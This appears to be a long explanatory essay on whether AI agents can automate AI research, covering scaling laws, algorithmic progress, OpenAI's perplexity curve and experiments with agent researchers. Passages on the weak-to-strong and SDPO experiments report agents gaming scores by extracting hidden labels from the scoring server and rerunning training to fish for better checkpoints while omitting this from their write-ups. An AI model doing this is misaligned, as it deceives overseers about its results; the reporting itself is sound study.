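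However, the comparison favours people. The human papers came from projects that had gone well enough for someone to write them up, whereas nobody had tested the AI proposals. Reviewers also correctly identified 86% of the AI proposals, which may have affected their scores, although they mistook 39% of the human papers for AI work. Most of the six models were small or cheap, and none of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. The results give reason to doubt ideas that seem good but haven't been tested, but they can't rule out that the best current models already produce better ones.

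### Do academics spend most of their time on ideas?

Academic researchers do engineering as well as come up with ideas. In two experiments by Si and colleagues, writing a proposal took an average of 5.5 hours and carrying one out took an average of 103 hours. On these rough figures, coming up with the idea took about 5% of the project's hours.

The 5.5 hours probably understate the time that ideas take, because they leave out years of reading and all the ideas that a researcher drops before writing anything down. Twelve of the 49 writers also had their idea before the study began. But even if ideas took ten times as long, they would account for only about a third of the total time. The 103 hours also include analysing results and writing the paper, and the study doesn't separate these from coding. A time diary kept by doctoral students would be much better evidence.

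The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024, some of them at universities, described research similarly. Supervisors probably spend more of their time on ideas than their students do. Frontier labs also produce new ideas. Other researchers could learn from Moonshot's QK-Clip, for example, as they would from any academic result.

Coding agents can already do some of a doctoral student's daily work. In the January 2026 experiments, Claude 4.5 models got more than 90% of their own ideas for the speed contest to run and produce a result. This is far less than a finished paper, and the organisers of ICLR tell new authors that a typical paper takes more work than any current agent can do by itself. They give no evidence for this claim, and they want to discourage hasty submissions.

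If agents did all 103 hours of work instantly, a project like those in the follow-up would take about a twentieth of the time, but only if it needed little computing. In the speed contest, the AI search produced 800 ideas, each needing a 25-minute training run. A student with four GPUs might have to run them one after another, which would take two weeks.

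## Does AI progress come mainly from scale or from new ideas?

Recent AI progress has come from both scale and new ideas, and each makes the other more valuable, so estimates of how much each contributed vary widely. The split matters for forecasts because if models improve mainly through adding compute and fixing whatever breaks, agents that run experiments well but have few good ideas could automate most of AI research. But a lab using the same agents could wait years for the next advance if it depends on a new idea.

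### What the bitter lesson claims

The best-known argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton starts from the fact that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Most researchers work as if their compute were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge of the problem the main way to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform those that rely on built-in knowledge.

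Sutton bases this on a pattern he sees in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which always helps at first and is satisfying to do. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach of putting more computation into learning and search (checking huge numbers of possibilities). He calls the lesson bitter because researchers had hoped that building in their own knowledge would work best.

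His examples come from four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition, a statistical method called hidden Markov models beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later did better with even less human knowledge. Computer vision researchers used to build programs around edges and hand-designed features, then replaced these with neural networks.

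The pattern is striking, but Sutton picked cases in which more computation won. He doesn't count how often researchers scaled up a method and made no progress.

Sutton's lesson also leaves plenty of room for new ideas. Researchers had to invent hidden Markov models, self-play and convolution. He mentions convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image, as one of the few built-in assumptions that survived in vision. He claims that the most valuable ideas are general methods that keep improving with more compute. This doesn't imply that any particular general method will improve indefinitely, or that today's language models need only more compute to become AI researchers.

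Sutton himself rejects the stronger claim. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models imitate what people have written, have no real goal and don't learn from the consequences of what they do. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. Labs now use a lot of reinforcement learning, which partly meets this objection, but their models stop learning when training ends, and Sutton has in mind systems that keep learning.

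A doctoral student with four GPUs and three years has roughly fixed compute, so building human knowledge into a system may be the right choice for a thesis even if Sutton is right about the next twenty years. A lab that expects several times as much compute next year has more reason to look for methods that scale.

### How much compute is an idea worth?

Scaling laws make it possible to compare ideas with compute. A common form is

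$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen, and $C$ is the compute used in training. $E$ is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, $A\,C^{-\alpha}$, is the reducible error. $A$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls as compute grows.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found an $\alpha$ of about 0.05 for compute. CoRecursive, a software podcast, reproduces their plots, in which the error also follows a power law in the amount of data and the number of parameters. With $\alpha = 0.05$, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by

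$$10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$$

which is a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%. To halve it, a lab would need $2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

Now suppose that somebody invents a method that needs only half the compute for the same result. Every unit of compute then does the work of two, so $C$ becomes $2C$ in the formula:

$$L(C) = E + A\,(2C)^{-\alpha}$$

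An idea that doubles compute efficiency lowers the reducible error by about 3.4%, the same as doubling the number of chips. Moonshot's estimate of the efficiency gain from Muon was close to this. Three or four such ideas are worth about as much as ten times the compute, if their gains multiply. Researchers call the product of actual compute and these efficiency gains "effective compute".

This assumes that the method saves the same share of compute at every scale, but many methods don't. In the Stanford tests, the advantage of new optimizers shrank as models grew. Other methods become more useful with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, might be 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones in a training run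 of $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of $10^{25}$.

A scale-dependent method like this effectively has a larger $\alpha$. Say the old method has exponent $a$ and the new one a slightly larger exponent $b$. To match the new method at compute $C$, the old one would need compute proportional to $C^{b/a}$. The efficiency gain is therefore

$$k(C) \propto C^{\,b/a-1}$$

If $a$ is 0.05 and $b$ is 0.055, the gain doubles each time training compute grows a thousandfold. The inventor may have done no further work on the idea while other people bought more chips, so there is no obviously correct way to split the credit for the doubling.

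### Dividing the credit

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce a well-known estimate that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to under a hundredfold.

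Most of the rest depended on scale. As the researchers trained larger models, the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, increased its lead over the LSTM, an older kind of network. After extrapolating to the largest training runs, they could account for a gain of nearly 7,000 times, mostly from the switch to Transformers and from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data. That total depends on the extrapolation, but the experiments directly showed that small models gained far less than people had assumed.

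Both sides can use this result. One or two ideas seem to have contributed more than all the others combined, which supports the view that rare inventions drive the field. But those ideas would have contributed much less if nobody had scaled up.

Data is a third source of progress, and some earlier work counted it under algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated data from algorithms for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with $10^{19}$ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The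 two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, which is a gain of 1.9 times a year.

For comparison, the compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, which is 5.3 times a year. Efficiency gains multiply with compute, so the natural way to compare them is by their logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 5.3}{\ln 5.3 + \ln 1.9} \approx 0.72$$

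On this rough calculation, compute accounts for nearly three-quarters of the growth in effective compute. The figure is probably too high for frontier models. K2's training run used about 300,000 times as many operations as Patel and Han's largest run, and ideas that work better at larger scale would have gained value over that range. Labs also have methods and data that they don't publish.

Patel and Han themselves warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible, since many things break as models and clusters grow. QK-Clip, for example, didn't make K2 learn more from each token, but the run might have failed without a fix of this kind. They also suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without losing much.

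Their result bears on automation. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in data look like things an automated researcher could find by trial and error. For example, an agent could filter the training text in a hundred ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version that works best. This needs much less insight than inventing the Transformer did.

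### What OpenAI's curve shows

Evidence from frontier models used to be scarce because labs rarely published how well their base models (models after pretraining alone) predict text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published such results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a model to predict or compress a huge amount of data. He therefore treats prediction error as the key measure of progress.

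OpenAI measures this as log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with a short sentence. Give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". Do the same for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t$$

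This is the same kind of error as $L$ in the scaling law, and $e^{-L}$ converts it back into a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean). The test text was code from OpenAI's own codebase. Most of the figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the one for the unreleased model comes from 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

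| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Level where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small changes in prediction error evidently accompany large changes in what a model can do. Nobody had a formula for inferring from 0.76 that a model could solve open problems in mathematics, so a scaling law can forecast the error much better than when AI will be able to do research.

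*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A standard scaling law instead predicts that the absolute falls should get smaller if compute grows by the same factor every year, because the reducible error then shrinks by the same percentage every year.

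Something else must therefore have changed. OpenAI may have increased its training compute unusually fast, or found much better methods or data. Part of the change could also be a measurement artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI has changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and that the figures may not correct for this. The amount of test text was also small. Mowshowitz still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

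A less exciting explanation for the bend in METR's line is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and from compute it hadn't been able to use. The new model that started this, known as Spud, dates from about March 2026, close to where the line bends.

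A burst of delayed progress could explain much of the sevenfold jump in the rate of improvement, but not why the average rate over the whole period is also higher than the earlier rate. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.18 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the unreleased model in November 2026, or roughly 0.05 a year. That is about twice the earlier rate and a third of the recent one.

Could one work out how much effective compute the improvement took? Assume $\alpha = 0.05$ and take the fall from 0.91 to 0.76. If $E$ is zero, OpenAI needed

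$$\left(\frac{0.91}{0.76}\right)^{1/0.05} \approx 37$$

times the effective compute. If $E$ is 0.5, the reducible error fell from 0.41 to 0.26, and the same calculation gives about 9,000 times. Nobody knows $E$ for OpenAI's test, and $\alpha$ may differ as well, so the curve can't settle the matter. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of time. That would help a great deal, because a model that fell below the old curve at the same compute would have to owe its improvement to better methods or data.

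The curve also leaves out everything labs do after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point and publishes Anthropic's own curve. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training stages and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

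In 2026, pretraining improved sharply, but two indexes of model capabilities stayed on their existing trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. A base model could become much better without the finished model making full use of the improvement.

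Future progress may not need better pretraining either. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think it is plausible that current base models are already good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Roughly, this means a company would prefer having only AI researchers to having the best human researchers working without AI.

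### Is most progress incremental?

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that much of what advances the frontier can be automated even if AI doesn't have brilliant ideas. Its reasoning is that "eureka" moments such as the Transformer come years apart, and that between them researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The company's productivity data suggest that Claude is already good at this kind of work.

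The company also considers what would happen if Claude never developed good research taste. It says that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5% and AI did the rest instantly, then by Amdahl's law a lab could work 20 times as fast with people still making every important choice. In practice, the lab would run out of compute for experiments long before it reached that speed.

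An Anthropic project shows both the promise and the limits of this approach. Two researchers and a group of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed all the experiments they ran and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and the score, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to the models Anthropic deploys.

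Most changes to an AI system are certainly incremental, but the general argument is weaker if most of the improvement comes from the exceptions. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that it did between 2012 and 2023. The largest gain came from the Transformer, so someone who could do all the incremental work but couldn't invent the Transformer would have missed it.

Enough small gains can make up for this. Ten improvements that each halve the compute needed would together reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. But the Stanford team found that the best optimizers made training its largest models 1.1 times as efficient, and it would take more than 70 improvements of that size to save as much. Such gains also may not keep adding up, since two of them may fix the same problem.

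Reasoning models are the most recent change in direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a set of machine-learning puzzles on which models had only five attempts and no outside tools, a set-up that labs hadn't focused on in training. Epoch AI cautions that several things changed within a few months, including how much reinforcement learning labs used and how much compute models used to answer a question.

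In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each lab sped up only once, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. If so, METR's guess that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration is much too high, and a new training method caused most of it.

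It is debatable, though, whether reasoning training was a new idea. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and people were already prompting models to reason step by step. Someone at Anthropic could fairly describe the shift as combining known parts, scaling up and fixing what broke. Sutton's supporters could add that it puts more computation into learning, as he recommends in "The Bitter Lesson". Much of the dispute about incremental progress is about how to classify cases like this, and the history of AI has too few of them for statistics to help.

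### What skeptics think is missing

Many researchers doubt that scaling up current AI approaches will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly any intellectual work as well as people. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). According to a summary in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

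About 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. The overall figure doesn't show whether these groups disagreed, but it does imply that a clear majority of respondents outside companies doubted that scaling would suffice. The share of skeptics among them was between about 70%, if every company respondent was skeptical, and about 94%, if none was.

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report's expert panel thought that current systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously and lack the structured memory of events that people have. The panel also saw gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world.

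The panel's 24 researchers did their work between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and later progress has weakened some of these doubts. Anthropic notes that its best model could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and of 12 hours two years later. Tasks that long are hard to complete without some ability to plan. This progress is weaker evidence about continual learning, because a system can work for 12 hours and start its next task having learned nothing from the last one.

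The survey question also differs greatly from the question of automating AI research. It covers only scaling, and no lab relies on scaling alone. A respondent might have counted reasoning models as a current approach or as a new idea separate from scaling. AGI would presumably have to handle the physical and social situations that the panel worried about, whereas automating AI research mostly requires writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Someone could consistently answer "very unlikely" and still expect labs to automate their research by 2028.

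In one of Anthropic's three scenarios for the future, the trend stalls because scaling can't produce the judgement of a great researcher. Further progress might then require a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer. The company thinks this scenario is unlikely, mainly because no ability it can measure has levelled off so far. That is reasonable evidence about the next year or two, but weaker evidence about research judgement, which nobody measures well.

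### What this means for a forecast

People who think scale is enough need AI to take over the engineering, so they can watch coding agents and extend the trend. People who expect a missing idea also need someone to find it, and coding benchmarks provide little information about when that will happen. A simple formula shows how far apart this can put them:

$$P = e\,[(1 - m) + m f]$$

$P$ is the probability of full automation by the end of 2028, $e$ is the probability that AI can do all the engineering by then, $m$ is the probability that full automation also needs a missing idea, and $f$ is the probability that somebody finds that idea in time.

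Suppose two researchers agree that $e$ is 70% and that major ideas arrive about every seven years, the gap between the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. If the timing is random, the chance of one in the next two years is about 25%. (This is generous, because the next major idea might not be the missing one.) The researcher who thinks scale is probably enough sets $m$ at 10% and gets a $P$ of 65%, close to Clark's forecast. The other sets $m$ at 80% and gets 28%. They use the same definition and have the same opinion of coding agents, but one would say that full automation will probably happen by 2028 and the other that it probably won't.

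AI might also speed up the search for ideas. If it made major ideas arrive three times as often, the skeptic's figure would rise to 46%, while the other researcher's would barely change, to 67%. Skeptics should therefore care much more about whether AI can invent new methods than whether it can write better code.

Pachocki thinks AI might soon have deep new ideas about AI research. He writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as early as 2027. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex has already contributed to insights about pretraining. The recent advances in mathematics include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician and Claude published with about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Results like that make it hard to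 maintain that AI can't have deep new ideas.

Lean can confirm a proof with little compute, but a new pretraining method may need an expensive run to show whether it works. Methods whose benefits depend on scale are the hardest to check. In Davidson's example, an agent testing mixture-of-experts models in small runs would see a gain of only 10% and might well abandon them. A search that relies on small experiments could therefore be most likely to miss the most important ideas. A lab can afford more large tests than a university can, but not thousands of them.

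The dependence of algorithmic progress on scale also affects what would happen after full automation. Forecasters often use a ratio $r$, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In many models, if $r$ is above 1, AI systems that improve their own software progress faster and faster even with a fixed stock of chips. Estimates of $r$ come from years when compute was growing, which made new algorithms look better than they would have with fixed compute.

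Davidson shows how a company could correct for this, again with invented numbers. Suppose a 2026 model used $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and the 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. If the company trained with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of $10^{25}$, the 2025 methods might need only $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson considers a correction of this size small, but it would reduce the measured growth rate, and therefore $r$, by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 for $r$ would fall to about 0.9, changing the forecast from runaway progress to a slowdown.

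In *Updates from METR report*, a post about METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson (2026) writes that the evidence moved him strongly towards an early date for full automation but only moderately towards an explosion in capabilities afterwards, because compute could still become the bottleneck. He adds that people who doubt that AI caused the recent acceleration can't dismiss it, because if AI added little research labour and models still improved twice as fast, then progress must have become easier, which would also help an automated lab.

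## Is the test of AI research a better model or a publishable paper?

AI research passes what could be called the better-model test if it improves something measurable, such as a model's accuracy or training cost, and the gain holds at a larger scale. It passes the paper test if experts judge the result new, sound and significant. AI agents are now very good at raising scores in small experiments, but their gains don't always hold outside those experiments, and reviewers still reject most of their papers.

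Muon passes both tests. It came out of the public speed contest that Jordan started, and labs have since used it to train trillion-parameter models. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) classes it as a breakthrough.

Other results pass only one of the two tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol, given a short prompt, chose the settings and chips for training Luna and ran the script. That is useful to OpenAI, but few reviewers would call it a new idea. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, The AI Scientist, that wrote a paper good enough for a conference workshop. The workshop paper reported a negative result and didn't make any model better.

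Some AI agents' research yields neither a better model nor a publishable paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, and those papers' authors rejected what the agents produced.

| | The gain holds at larger scale | No lasting gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts judge it new, sound and significant** | Muon, which people invented | The AI Scientist's workshop paper (by a workshop's lower standard) |
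| **Experts don't** | Sol's training of Luna | The two agent-written papers that the original authors rejected |

It is hard to find an equally clear example of an agent passing both tests.

### What can agents do when there is a score?

In Anthropic's April 2026 safety experiment, AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the method.

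The problem was to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, after learning only from the teacher's error-prone labels. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

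$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{method}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's performance and $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the student's performance when trained on correct labels. If the teacher got 60% right and the ceiling was 80%, the researchers' 0.23 would mean the student got about 65% right, and the agents' 0.97 would mean it got about 79% right.

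Nine Claude agents worked in parallel for five days and shared their findings on a forum. They sent predictions to a server that returned only a score. One of their methods, which scored 0.75, checked how well each of the teacher's labels fitted the way the student already grouped similar examples, then trained the student on the half that fitted best.

The human result is a fairly low baseline. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and weren't trying to invent a new one. If they worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours in total, compared with 800 for the agents. But the agents were cheap, at $22 per agent-hour including computing, according to Anthropic.

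Besides the problem and the score, the team gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from. When it didn't, the agents converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Anthropic calls this direction-setting the only meaningful role people played.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In a version of the task about checking maths answers, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they didn't need the teacher. In a version about code, they ran the programs to see which worked. They also extracted hidden labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The team hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions didn't help unless the limit was extremely tight.

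The team used the chat task for its main result because it was harder to cheat on, then tried two of the agents' methods on the maths and coding tasks. The best method worked on both, so it wasn't specific to one dataset. The other worked on maths but failed on code because it relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much worse on code.

A score can also leave out something important even if nobody cheats. In March 2026 research listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers said they would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A lab that counted passing tests would overestimate how much usable work its agents were doing.

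### Do the gains hold at a larger scale?

Anthropic tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the training system for its own products. The method treated the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence and combined them with the student's own preferences to estimate the right answer. It had scored 0.78 on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within random variation.

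This result fails the better-model test, but it isn't decisive. Anthropic tested only one method, which wasn't the one that scored 0.97. The team suspects it extracted the larger model's preferences poorly, since it tried only the simplest way to extract them. A researcher who believed in the method would probably try again, as Moonshot's team did when Muon's advantage shrank.

Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The best method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. That is encouraging, but frontier models are usually far more than 4.5 times the size of small test models.

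METR looked at all 77 records set from May 2024 to March 2026 in the speed contest that produced Muon. Together, they cut the training time on eight H100 chips from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times. METR rated each record for how deep the idea was.

Fairly shallow changes did most of the work. One contestant got a 30% speedup largely by switching to a newly released software library. Shallow and moderate changes together account for a speedup of about 21 times. Since speedups multiply, the deep ideas and breakthroughs, Muon included, contributed a factor of only about

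$$\frac{31}{21} \approx 1.5$$

The pattern is similar when techniques are grouped by origin. Those that contestants imported unchanged gave a 6.7-fold speedup, compared with 3.0-fold for those they adapted and 1.6-fold for those they invented.

This supports Anthropic's argument that most progress is incremental, at least on a small model with many published techniques to draw on. But the contest probably undervalues Muon, because a score from a small experiment doesn't measure how useful a technique is for larger models. Muon was one part of a 1.5-fold speedup in the contest, and several labs also used it to train some of the largest open models in the world.

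Testing agents on bigger models would help, but it takes a lot of compute. The OpenRSI Index, a benchmark still in preview, will compare agents with the human recipes behind open models. One of its tasks covers models from 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters, which is still small by a lab's standards. Each run takes 18,432 H100-hours, or more than six months on four H100s.

### Can agents find a method nobody has given them?

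Four of the contest's records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none relied on an idea invented for the contest. But one agent, Station, noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

Four records are too few to show that agents are less inventive than people. About a third of the later records did involve an invention. If agents were exactly as inventive as the other contestants, the chance that none of their four records would include one is still

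$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4 \approx 20\%$$

No one knows how many attempts failed first or how much the people guided the agents. In July 2026, METR made the more general point that reports of AI contributions to such problems are biased towards successes.

Epoch AI avoided this problem by choosing the comparison in advance and reporting the failures. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a method people had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, about what an academic with four GPUs could use in a month.

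Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over an existing baseline, and Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. The 15% accounts for Sol's method making training much slower. Without that adjustment, the figure is 35%. Sol also seems to have achieved its gain by copying methods it had already learned.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they reran almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck alone. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

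Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched its result. GPT-6 Astra did best of all by rebuilding part of SDPO, without citing a source for the idea. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. The hard part in these cases was telling a bad idea from a good one that didn't work yet, which matters at least as much in a lab as in a university.

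The two experiments used similar measures, but agents closed 97% of the gap in Anthropic's and little of it in Epoch AI's because the conditions were much easier at Anthropic. Each training run took less than two hours, the agents could check their score as often as they liked, and the existing methods they had to beat were weak. Epoch AI's agents started from a strong baseline and were measured against a method that had already proved good enough to publish. Frontier labs have some problems of each kind, so neither percentage is a good estimate of the share of a lab's research that agents could do.

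### How do AI-written papers fare with reviewers?

The AI Scientist does all the steps of a small research project. It proposes ideas, discards those too similar to published work, writes and runs the code, and writes the paper. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on interesting failures. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones.

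One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, but the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed with the organisers beforehand, and judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so it would have accepted about two of three average papers. People didn't edit the papers, but they picked the most promising output at each stage. The result showed that a system could produce an acceptable workshop paper without human writing, but not that it could do so reliably.

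Later papers got into more selective venues, with more human help. Kirgis and colleagues note that the main ACL 2025 conference, a leading venue for language research, accepted a paper by a system called Zochi. People helped prepare the manuscript and reply to reviewers. The paper presented a way to get chatbots to break their rules over several turns of conversation, which could be valuable to a safety team but doesn't directly make a model more capable. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a paper about training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual way of working out how to adjust each weight. People checked and edited that paper before the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted it as a main talk.

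ICAIS 2025, a conference about AI scientists, accepted 31.7% of 82 AI-generated papers and 50.0% of 32 human-written ones, according to *AiraXiv* (2026). With so few papers, some of that gap could be chance. People who write papers for a conference like this may also not be typical of researchers at NeurIPS or ICLR.

### Why did the original authors reject the agents' work?

Kirgis and colleagues wanted judges who knew the subject better than ordinary reviewers do. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but hadn't made them public, and gave each team's research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and as much GPU time as the authors thought the question needed. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper using the NeurIPS criteria. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation because the agent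 works on the same question as a human team without seeing its work.

One question was whether researchers can split a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect that a model making predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because new data differ from the old.

| | Controlling traits | Detecting lost accuracy | Main objections |
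|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 | Poor choice of data; conclusions that didn't follow |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Dense writing that buried the main results |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | Little advantage over existing methods |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | A few new elements, mostly built on earlier work |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) | |

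In the study of traits, the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. The reviewer pointed out that this could be circular. He also thought the agent had hand-picked its five traits, which included "cheerful" and "verbose", for no good reason. In the other study, the agent tried several warning signs from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that none could. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

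Yet both reviewers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong later. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other had dropped all six of its ideas within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and never tried a fundamentally new one. The agents consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

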